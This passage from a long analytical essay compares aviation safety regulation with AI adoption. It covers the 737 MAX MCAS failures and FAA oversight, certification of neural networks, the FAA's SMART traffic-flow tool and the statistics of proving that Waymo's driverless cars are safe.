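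MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. The MAX has two of these, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could bring the nose back up. MCAS then reset after five seconds and pushed it down again, for as long as the false reading lasted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). To stop it, the crew had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches.

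Boeing originally limited MCAS to high speeds and unusual manoeuvres, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the change.

Boeing accepted a single sensor because it did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to need a backup. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, and the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or other pilots.

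When the pilot is the backup, a system's reliability depends partly on how often pilots respond correctly. The FAA later assumed that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. On that assumption, to meet aviation's standard of one failure per billion flight-hours, the sensor could give a dangerous false reading only once in 10 million hours. Even if every MAX had flown nonstop, the fleet could not have flown much more than 6 million hours before the second crash, and by then at least two sensors had failed in this way. The FAA had already had warning of the problem from at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

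Boeing also had a safer version of MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and training. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about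 the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### How the FAA missed it

US regulators have relied on private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. At Boeing, the FAA authorises some of the company's own employees to check designs on its behalf. It makes sense to leave routine work to people who know the aircraft well, so that the FAA can concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. The FAA also has little choice, since its Seattle certification office, which mainly oversees Boeing, has about 40 staff. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

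This only works if someone recognises what is new and dangerous. The FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS, but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA's certification engineers reviewed the software in detail only after the first crash. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the redesign, but that the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not.

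The MAX also received less scrutiny because it was a variant. The FAA has never required a new version of the 737 to get a completely new type certification. For a variant, it mainly examines the changes and relies on the manufacturer to say which are significant, as The Columbian reported from an inspector general's review. The FAA also excused the MAX from having a modern system for displaying and ranking cockpit warnings, after Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive.

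Because the industry relies on design stability, manufacturers have a motive to describe large changes as small ones. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulation cannot fully prevent this. Regulators can require more scrutiny of new designs than of "light modifications", but they cannot define a light modification perfectly, so much depends on the manufacturer's judgement and culture.

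Boeing's culture made independent judgement harder. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. That year, an employee who did this work warned colleagues about false sensor data and repeated activations of MCAS, problems that later contributed to both crashes, but did not tell the FAA.

A manufacturer and a regulator, like a pair of flight computers, protect passengers only if they fail independently. With the 737 MAX, the FAA relied on Boeing's staff, assumptions about pilots and view of what was new, so it was likely to repeat Boeing's mistakes.

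The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it still led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. In a statement published by AJOT, the committee's senior Republicans also said that the FAA had followed its process, and called on the agency to re-evaluate its assumptions. The Democratic staff blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The Republican account is arguably more worrying for anyone who hopes to copy aviation's rules, because it means that companies can follow them and still produce a dangerous aircraft.

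### Between the crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia flew a MAX with a newly fitted, faulty sensor, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them how to switch off the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Although the United and TWA incidents had led to a national reporting system decades earlier, the second crew was not told that the first had used the switches.

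On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. The agency had drafted a reference to MCAS and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

The FAA then estimated the risk of further crashes using its standard Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, and its staff presented the results on 11 December. They expected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not fix MCAS, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The House committee, which published the analysis a year later, says this meant more than 2,900 deaths over 30 years, or about one crash every two years, though Marco News gives the period as 45 years. The Congressional Research Service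 puts the expected death rate at 2.68 per million flight-hours, about 27 times the FAA's limit.

The FAA concluded that Boeing had to redesign the software but let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Aerospace America reported that FAA administrator Steve Dickson later defended this decision by saying the agency had thought its directive was enough.

On the FAA's own figures, the decision was not obviously reckless. The projected 15.4 crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years amount to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. The much smaller fleet of that time would have flown around 300 aircraft-years by then, so the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly 3%.

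But the estimate was far too low. Between May 2017, when the MAX entered service, and the second crash, the fleet flew for at most 700 aircraft-years, or one crash for every 350. At that rate, the planned fleet of 4,800 would have had more than one crash a month. Two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, and the first crew had not received the FAA's directive. Still, the difference is too large for bad luck alone to explain. The most likely explanation is the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. That assumption was much like the one Boeing had used to justify the single sensor, and the 2012 simulator test had already given reason to doubt it.

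Boeing meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

### The grounding and the new law

The day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries' regulators that it expected to require design changes by April, but it did not ground the aircraft. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded it before the FAA did. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, and says new satellite data had shown similarities between the two flights.

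In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that a fix might take about six weeks. The grounding lasted 20 months, partly because investigators found other safety problems. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and the authorities agreed on simulator training for pilots.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks, bans them from unduly pressuring employees who do certification work for the FAA, and directs the FAA to review its guidance on how pilots interact with aircraft systems. It also repeals parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. When Congress passed the 2018 law, only one person had died in an accident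 on a US airline since 2009, and that long period of safety may have made caution look like needless delay.

The reforms have limits. Manufacturers' employees still do certification work for the FAA. The inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changes to existing aircraft, the rule most relevant to the MAX, and the inspector general's website still lists that recommendation as open. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff also found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, when public scrutiny of Boeing and the FAA was probably at its peak.

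### The door plug

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, broke off an Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the nearest seats were empty. Downer wrote soon afterwards that early evidence pointed to missing bolts. He found this more troubling than a complicated failure. When a manufacturer is responsible for an airliner's failure, the cause is usually something its tests could not have revealed, but any manufacturer should be able to make sure bolts are in place. He saw the mistake as a sign that Boeing's culture had declined, but warned against drawing large conclusions from a few cases.

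The failure also raises questions about oversight in the factory. Every finished airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate to confirm that it matches the approved design, and this one had apparently received its certificate without all its bolts. In June 2018, a supervisor at the MAX factory had warned a Boeing manager that schedule pressure was harming quality, and said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. These production problems apply less directly to AI because every copy of a model is identical, although customers can set the copies up in very different ways.

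### How far the safeguards worked

The MAX shows that a strong safety system can fail badly, but not that such systems usually fail. It is one aircraft, and airliners as a whole have remained extremely safe. A more pessimistic reading is that aviation's safeguards failed under commercial pressure, so weaker safeguards elsewhere will fail more often. The evidence about Boeing supports this reading, and many industries do have weaker safeguards. In the United States, for example, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Quartz noted after the crashes that regulators generally act only once someone has found a defect.

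Optimists can reply that two crashes grounded a worldwide fleet for 20 months and that few other industries would face such a response, although regulators have suspended driverless cars after less harm. Companies in other industries noticed, including the carmaker Daimler. Quartz quoted its head at the time, Dieter Zetsche, as saying that even if driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers, "one spectacular incident" could make them much harder to accept.

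This reply is right about what happened after the second crash, but the months before it are harder to explain. By December 2018, a widely reported crash had killed 189 people, the FAA knew that MCAS had played a part, and its own analysis predicted more crashes, yet the aircraft kept flying. After the second crash, regulators had two very similar accidents to compare, and those abroad could ground the MAX without waiting for the FAA. Both conditions would often be missing with AI. Many of its errors would be too scattered to compare, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers could, if someone required it to, withdraw the model much faster than airlines can ground a fleet.

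The MAX is also poor evidence that adoption is slow when errors can be disastrous. Boeing applied for approval in 2012, airlines were carrying passengers on the MAX by 2017, and 387 were in service less than two years later. Competition pushed Boeing to move quickly, and the MAX's resemblance to a trusted older aircraft made that easier. Fear of a crash did little to slow adoption until two had happened. An AI product that looks like a small update to a trusted system could also spread quickly, then stop suddenly if its failures are visible and someone has the power to halt its use.

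## AI in cockpits and air traffic control

Aviation is adopting AI slowly in aircraft and quickly in air traffic management. Regulators in Europe and the United States have spent years working out how to approve learned software, which a computer derives from examples, for aircraft, and they have not finished. The FAA took 50 days to extend an AI tool for managing air traffic from the Washington area to the whole country. Both uses are in the same industry, with the same strong regulators and fear of crashes, so something else must explain the difference.

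### Why neural networks do not fit the software rules

Manufacturers usually show that aircraft software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. Level A, the highest, is for software whose failure could cause a crash.

The standard requires engineers to write down what the system must do, then break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code from them without guessing. They must be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement and every requirement forward to code. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If some lines never run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome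 by itself.

This process checks that software meets its specification but doesn't establish that the specification is wise. MCAS on the 737 MAX did what Boeing had specified, which was to act on readings from one sensor.

A neural network breaks the chain of traceability near the start. Suppose engineers want software that finds a runway in a camera image. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in rain or low sun, so they use a neural network. They collect labelled images, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, so engineers cannot trace individual weights back to requirements.

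Measuring code coverage doesn't help either. The code that runs a network is short and consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, so a handful of images may be enough to run every line. The tests could cover all the code and the network could still mistake a motorway for a runway. Testing every possible input is impossible, because even for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

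The difficulty with a neural network is that nobody can predict, from reading it, what it will output for an image it has never processed. This is true even when the network gives the same output for the same input every time, like ordinary software, as it can once engineers freeze its weights after training.

### What learning assurance would add

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its proposed solution learning assurance. It keeps DO-178C's methods for the ordinary code around a network and adds checks on the data and the training. For the runway finder, the developer would have to:

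1. define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as the weather, the light, the types of runway and the angles of approach;
2. show that the images cover those conditions in realistic proportions and have correct labels;
3. keep the images for the final test apart from those used in training;
4. measure how well the trained network handles new images and small disturbances, such as dirt on the lens;
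5. confirm that the network still behaves the same way on the aircraft's own computer, and detect when it meets conditions outside its limits.

A developer who does all this has good evidence that the network works in the conditions it was built for. But the evidence is statistical, so the rule of three applies. To support an error rate below one in a billion from tests alone, the developer would need the network to process 3 billion independent images without an error. A camera can record that many, but successive frames from one landing are nearly identical and don't count as independent tests.

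Engineers can avoid some of this by letting the network do only part of the job. Conventional software could compare the network's runway position with the one from satellite navigation, and reject the network's answer when the two disagree. This again relies on redundancy, which works only if the two sources rarely fail together.

Downer's problem of relevance also applies to learning assurance. A developer can show that the images cover every condition on the list, but the list includes only conditions that somebody thought of.

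Neural networks are also harder to repair than aircraft. After the Comet crashes, manufacturers could change the windows without changing the rest of the aircraft. Retraining a network to fix one mistake may change how it behaves elsewhere, so the developer has to test it all again. Aviation's cycle of investigation and correction can still work for neural networks, but less of a network's earlier track record applies after each correction than an aircraft's would.

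### Roadmap dates and approvals

EASA's first AI roadmap, published in February 2020, expected AI to assist pilots by 2025 and commercial aircraft to fly autonomously by 2035. The first date has passed, and neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have approved a neural network for any function whose failure could bring down an airliner.

EASA had expected AI to be helping pilots in 2025, but it published its first proposed AI rules only in November of that year. The proposed rules set general standards for AI systems that assist people or work alongside them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

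In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is elsewhere or absent. The AI systems it presented at a conference in Cologne in September were more modest. The ten systems, chosen from 50 entries, included a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options and notice what they are unsure of. Ryan quotes the assistant's maker as saying "the pilot remains the decision-maker."

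The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for writing guidance and contains no detailed standard for developers to meet. It separates learned AI, whose weights stay fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing, because the FAA can examine a fixed system once but would have to keep examining one that changes. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where it can.

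The main industry standard for certifying machine learning in aviation is also late. SAE International, an American engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint effort to write it in 2019, but the document, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition is meant to cover only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which leaves out much of what EASA's newest guidance discusses.

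In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval processes and speed up the introduction of automated cockpit technology (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). That agreement is still far from an approved product, and autonomous airliners by 2035 now look unlikely. In 2025 EASA concluded that it could not yet establish that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two.

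The rules explain only part of the delay. An airliner that still needs two pilots gains only a little from a learned assistant, and airlines keep aircraft for decades, so suppliers may have had limited reason to hurry. Regulators have approved automation that uses conventional software. In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft on its own if the pilot collapses. The regulatory obstacle for learned software is the lack of an accepted way to show that it is safe.

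### What SMART does

The FAA's air traffic tool is called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. Air Space Intelligence, a start-up, built it under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. The FAA unveiled it in September 2026 and began using it on 21 September around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude across the United States.

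SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where too many aircraft will converge and suggests other routes or schedules. The FAA currently closes off bad weather in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. SMART is supposed to help planners find those gaps and predict how long they will last.

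*Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that specialists in an office near Washington study SMART's output and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre. The centre passes them to controllers, who decide whether to use them. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, says the AI does the computation and the human operator is "the decider". Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

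SMART therefore only advises on the flow of traffic and doesn't keep aircraft apart. If it recommends a bad route, controllers still watch the aircraft on radar and pilots still have their own weather radar and collision warnings, so the most likely result of an error is a delay.

The published evidence for SMART is thin. The FAA says that it helped to reroute 180 flights during the seven-week trial and saved an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel on each, or 30 hours and 14,400 gallons in total. These figures cover only flights where somebody took the advice, so they don't show how often SMART made poor suggestions that people rejected.

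The trial is even weaker evidence of safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the rule of three supports only a claim that fewer than one in 60 would. Alaska Airlines has used Air Space Intelligence's route-planning software since 2021, but an airline plans only its own flights, while the FAA has to manage everyone's at once. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working tool like SMART, so the FAA can't rely on another country's record either.

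### What House Democrats asked

On 9 October, soon after the launch, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that front-line staff had received at most a few days' notice of the tool (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They also asked whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performed in severe weather or with faulty data.

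Four days later, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. The request had 23 signatures, according to Johnsson (2026) in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* that the Democrats wanted auditors to examine how the FAA had managed the safety risks, what measurable standards it used to judge SMART, and how it had planned the tool's development and introduction. They feared that SMART might interfere with controllers' judgement or "hallucinate safety-critical information", meaning invent it.

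The signers of the 9 October letter understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national use. An evaluation of that length starting on 21 September would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50. If the signers were right, the FAA dropped almost half of the evaluation, or at least did not wait for its result.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They also asked about reports that the agency had retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

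All of these letters came from the opposition party, and they contain questions rather than findings. The FAA may have tested the tool carefully without showing the results to anyone outside the agency. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the sharpest critics, was partly reassured after speaking to the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, though he still signed the October letter. The letters do show that members of the committee that oversees the FAA could not get the evidence two weeks after the tool went national. By contrast, an airliner's manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before the plane can carry passengers.

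### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped most departures across the country for more than four hours, its longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communication links became unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA later counted about 12,462 cancellations but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

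The timing made it natural to suspect SMART. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said "we're looking at that" when asked about it on television that afternoon. By the evening officials had ruled it out. Duffy said SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. He and other officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing network. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported Duffy's statement that recently installed digital equipment had kept working.

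Later findings changed that account but still did not implicate SMART. The trouble began with a new router that technicians were installing in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper to fibre-optic lines. The FAA said its equipment had faced roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent switch to fibre had made it worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

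Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation the next day. Technicians had tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. They came back on 13 November and had trouble again because of a flaw in the fibre line, but one of them "ultimately forced it through". According to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), that set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which spread across the network. The failure started with an attempt to replace old, vulnerable equipment.

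The FAA, Duffy's department and Air Space Intelligence all had an interest in clearing SMART. L3Harris, however, would have gained from blaming somebody else's new software, because Duffy had publicly criticised the company for being slow to find the fault, but it blamed routers. Together with Bedford's account of the installation, this makes a link between SMART and the fault very unlikely.

The outage is relevant to how aviation handles new technology on the ground. *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reported that the same kind of router had worked in 68 earlier projects. By the rule of three, 68 successes rule out only a failure rate above about one in 23, at 95% confidence. The FAA also had a clear warning about this kind of mistake 17 years before the nationwide ground stop. In 2009, a technician from Harris (later L3Harris) misconfigured a router during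 similar work and delayed 820 flights.

The government also kept pushing to modernise after a costly failure. The FAA paused new installations of the router and turned off the faulty function on more than 60 others, much as it would order airlines to repair a fault in an aircraft. But Duffy raised his request to Congress for new air traffic equipment from $30 billion to $50.1 billion, telling senators that he did not have "the luxury of going slow" (Rosenberg, 2026, *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*). Failures can speed up the adoption of new technology, including AI, when people blame them on old technology.

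### Has aviation held AI to existing standards?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite aviation as an industry whose regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. They wrote in April 2025, before SMART, and they are largely right about software installed in aircraft. Regulators have required the same level of safety from neural networks, and they have kept learned software out of critical functions until its developers can reach that level by some other means.

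Neural networks in aviation must meet the existing level of safety, but proving that they do requires a new method, because DO-178C is inadequate for this. An industry with only a general duty to be safe, and no detailed process like DO-178C, might not notice that a neural network was missing part of the usual proof. Aviation's delay therefore depends on standards so specific that a new technology can plainly fail to meet them, and few other consequential domains have such standards.

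The claim is unproven for SMART. Existing standards cover ground systems. The FAA has its own process for assessing safety risks, and RTCA publishes DO-278A, a companion to DO-178C for air traffic software. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, also lists AI in traffic control systems among the uses presumed to be "high-impact". Such uses require testing beforehand, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The FAA may have met all these requirements, but by late November it had not shown the lawmakers that it had.

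The memorandum's definition of high-impact AI is also open to interpretation. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects, so an agency can argue that the stricter rules don't apply because its experts decide and the software only informs them. The October letter asked the FAA whether it had reached that conclusion about SMART.

### Does the advisory label explain the difference?

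It makes sense to require less proof of reliability for a traffic planning tool than for flight controls, partly because people have more time to catch its mistakes. A planner may have an hour to reject a poor suggestion, while a pilot whose flight controls malfunction may have seconds.

But the label can't be the whole explanation, because the cockpit assistants in Cologne have the same one. Their makers also promise that a human will decide, and EASA wrote its first proposal for exactly this kind of system. In Europe, advisory systems in the cockpit still have to wait for rules on data, training and human factors.

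Who gives permission probably matters more. A company that wants to install software in an airliner must convince an outside regulator. With SMART, the FAA was the customer, the user and the safety authority, and its political leaders had promoted the project in public. One question in the October letter was whether the FAA's air traffic branch had chosen the launch date or the Department of Transportation had directed it. The 737 MAX showed the danger of a regulator depending too much on the company it oversees, and an agency that approves its own tool is even less independent.

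Advisory software can also reach the cockpit quickly. Pilots already use tablets for charts and calculations, and the FAA does not certify most of the apps the way it certifies installed equipment, as long as a failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety. The June 2026 agreement between the FAA and EASA aims to expand the use of portable devices in cockpits. Pilots could have an AI assistant on a tablet years before regulators approve one in the instrument panel, and a tired crew might rely on it as much as on an installed one.

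### When advice needs stronger proof

People tend to trust automated advice too much, especially when they are busy. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the October letter cites research on it. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are seriously wrong and *c* is the share of those that people catch, then

*rate of bad decisions = e × (1 − c)*

Suppose an advisory tool is wrong once in 100 times and people catch nine in ten of its errors. One decision in 1,000 will be bad. Now suppose the developer improves the tool so that it is wrong only once in 1,000 times, but people see so few errors that they stop checking carefully and catch only half. One decision in 2,000 will be bad, so a tenfold improvement in the software has only halved the number of bad decisions. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why nobody can judge an advisory system by testing the software alone.

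SMART's advice passes through three groups of people, but this offers less protection if they rely on each other's checks. If each group independently missed one bad recommendation in ten, only one in 1,000 would get through all three. However, a controller may assume that the command centre has checked a route, and the command centre may assume that the specialists have. If the later groups trust the first without checking, one in ten would get through. The questions in the October letter included whether controllers can overrule a recommendation after their own managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records it when they do.

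A tool that only advises planners could still make flying less safe, partly through what it leaves out. A planner who sees three suggested routes will probably choose one of them, and may not look for a storm the tool hasn't flagged. The FAA's crude rectangles waste airspace, but they keep aircraft well away from the weather. If planners start sending traffic through narrow gaps and a gap closes early, one controller could suddenly have many aircraft to redirect, which would be especially risky when controllers are short-staffed.

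SMART may not need to meet the standard for flight controls. A reasonable target might be fewer than one seriously bad recommendation in 10,000. Supporting that claim would take 30,000 recommendations without a seriously bad one, or about 23 years at the trial's pace of 180 accepted reroutes in 50 days. But the FAA could test SMART in months, without waiting for live traffic, by running it on records of past storms and schedules, having experienced planners judge the suggestions, and then watching how staff respond when some of the advice is deliberately wrong.

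Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that nobody should trust the tool too much until it has repeatedly proven reliable, which he said is "going to take a while." It may well take that long, but every en-route centre in the country already has the tool.

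## Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the use of AI most like airliners. Their mistakes can kill people in public, only a few companies run them, and regulators can take them off the road. If aviation's slow path predicts the pace of AI anywhere, it should here. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a former Google project now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### A long wait, then fast growth

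Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. At that time, developers almost always kept a trained operator behind the wheel. In October 2018, Waymo became the first company with a Californian permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo would limit these tests to five towns around its headquarters (Hawkins, 2018).

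Waymo supplied all the mileage figures below, two of them through The Verge and EVMagz. The ride figures come from CBS News, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), and state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google begins road tests, with operators at the wheel |
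| October 2018 | Waymo gets California's first fully driverless test permit |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| Early 2023 | 1 million driverless miles |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million driverless miles, in four cities |
| June 2025 | 96 million driverless miles |
| Late 2025 | About 170 million driverless miles; five cities; over 1 million rides a month in California |
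| June 2026 | 271.3 million driverless miles |
| September 2026 | About 357,000 rides a week in California |
| November 2026 | 15 cities; over 500,000 rides a week in all |

Waymo needed about 14 years to reach its first million driverless miles, and about three and a half more to reach 271 million. A lawmaker in 2022 would have been wrong to expect another slow decade, though the industry's record made that expectation reasonable.

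Regulation accounts for only part of the delay. Waymo got its first California permit more than four years before it completed a million driverless miles, so for much of that time it probably held back because its cars were not good enough. Once the cars were good enough, a single company could copy the same software into thousands of them, so long development does not imply slow spread afterwards.

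The service still accounts for a tiny share of American driving. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week in data to December 2025, while Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo drove about one mile in every 14,000. Its growth in California has also slowed. Waymo gave 50% more rides there in September 2026 than a year earlier, but its weekly rate was only 8% above the previous peak in April. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that driverless cars operate in some cities but have not yet spread through society.

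### What 275 million miles can show

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a death and *C* is the required level of confidence, the number of miles needed without any deaths is

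*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

With *C* at 95% and *R* at 0.9999999891, *n* is about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer when 3 is divided by the death rate per mile for human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet that caused none would probably be no worse than they are.

A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would need other methods such as simulation. At that speed, 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. Aviation's standard for a safety-critical system requires 3 billion hours, about 270 times as many, so matching human drivers is a much easier standard to meet.

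Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, 99% of RAND's figure, and at 4 million miles a week it would have passed that figure in July. It accumulated those miles mainly by running a taxi service. As with airlines, the evidence came from carrying the public before anyone had proved the service safe, although Waymo's passengers took much smaller risks than people who flew in the 1930s.

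But RAND's calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but the human death rate includes every death, regardless of fault. A fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two needs about 580 million.

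The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It includes motorcycles, lorries and country roads, while Waymo drives cars in cities. It also divides all deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. Dividing every death in a crash involving a Waymo by Waymo's miles alone therefore makes Waymo look worse, because most of those crashes also involve someone else's car.

On its safety page, Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, provide encouraging indirect evidence. Simulated Waymo cars avoided every crash when they replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when they replaced the other driver. However, Waymo ran these simulations itself. They also cover crashes that human drivers cause, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

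In their better-known calculations, Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving the difference, and a fleet only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, objects that RAND's statistics are inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which uses a different formula, and it hardly matters for a fleet 20% safer, which would have dozens of deaths over billions of miles.

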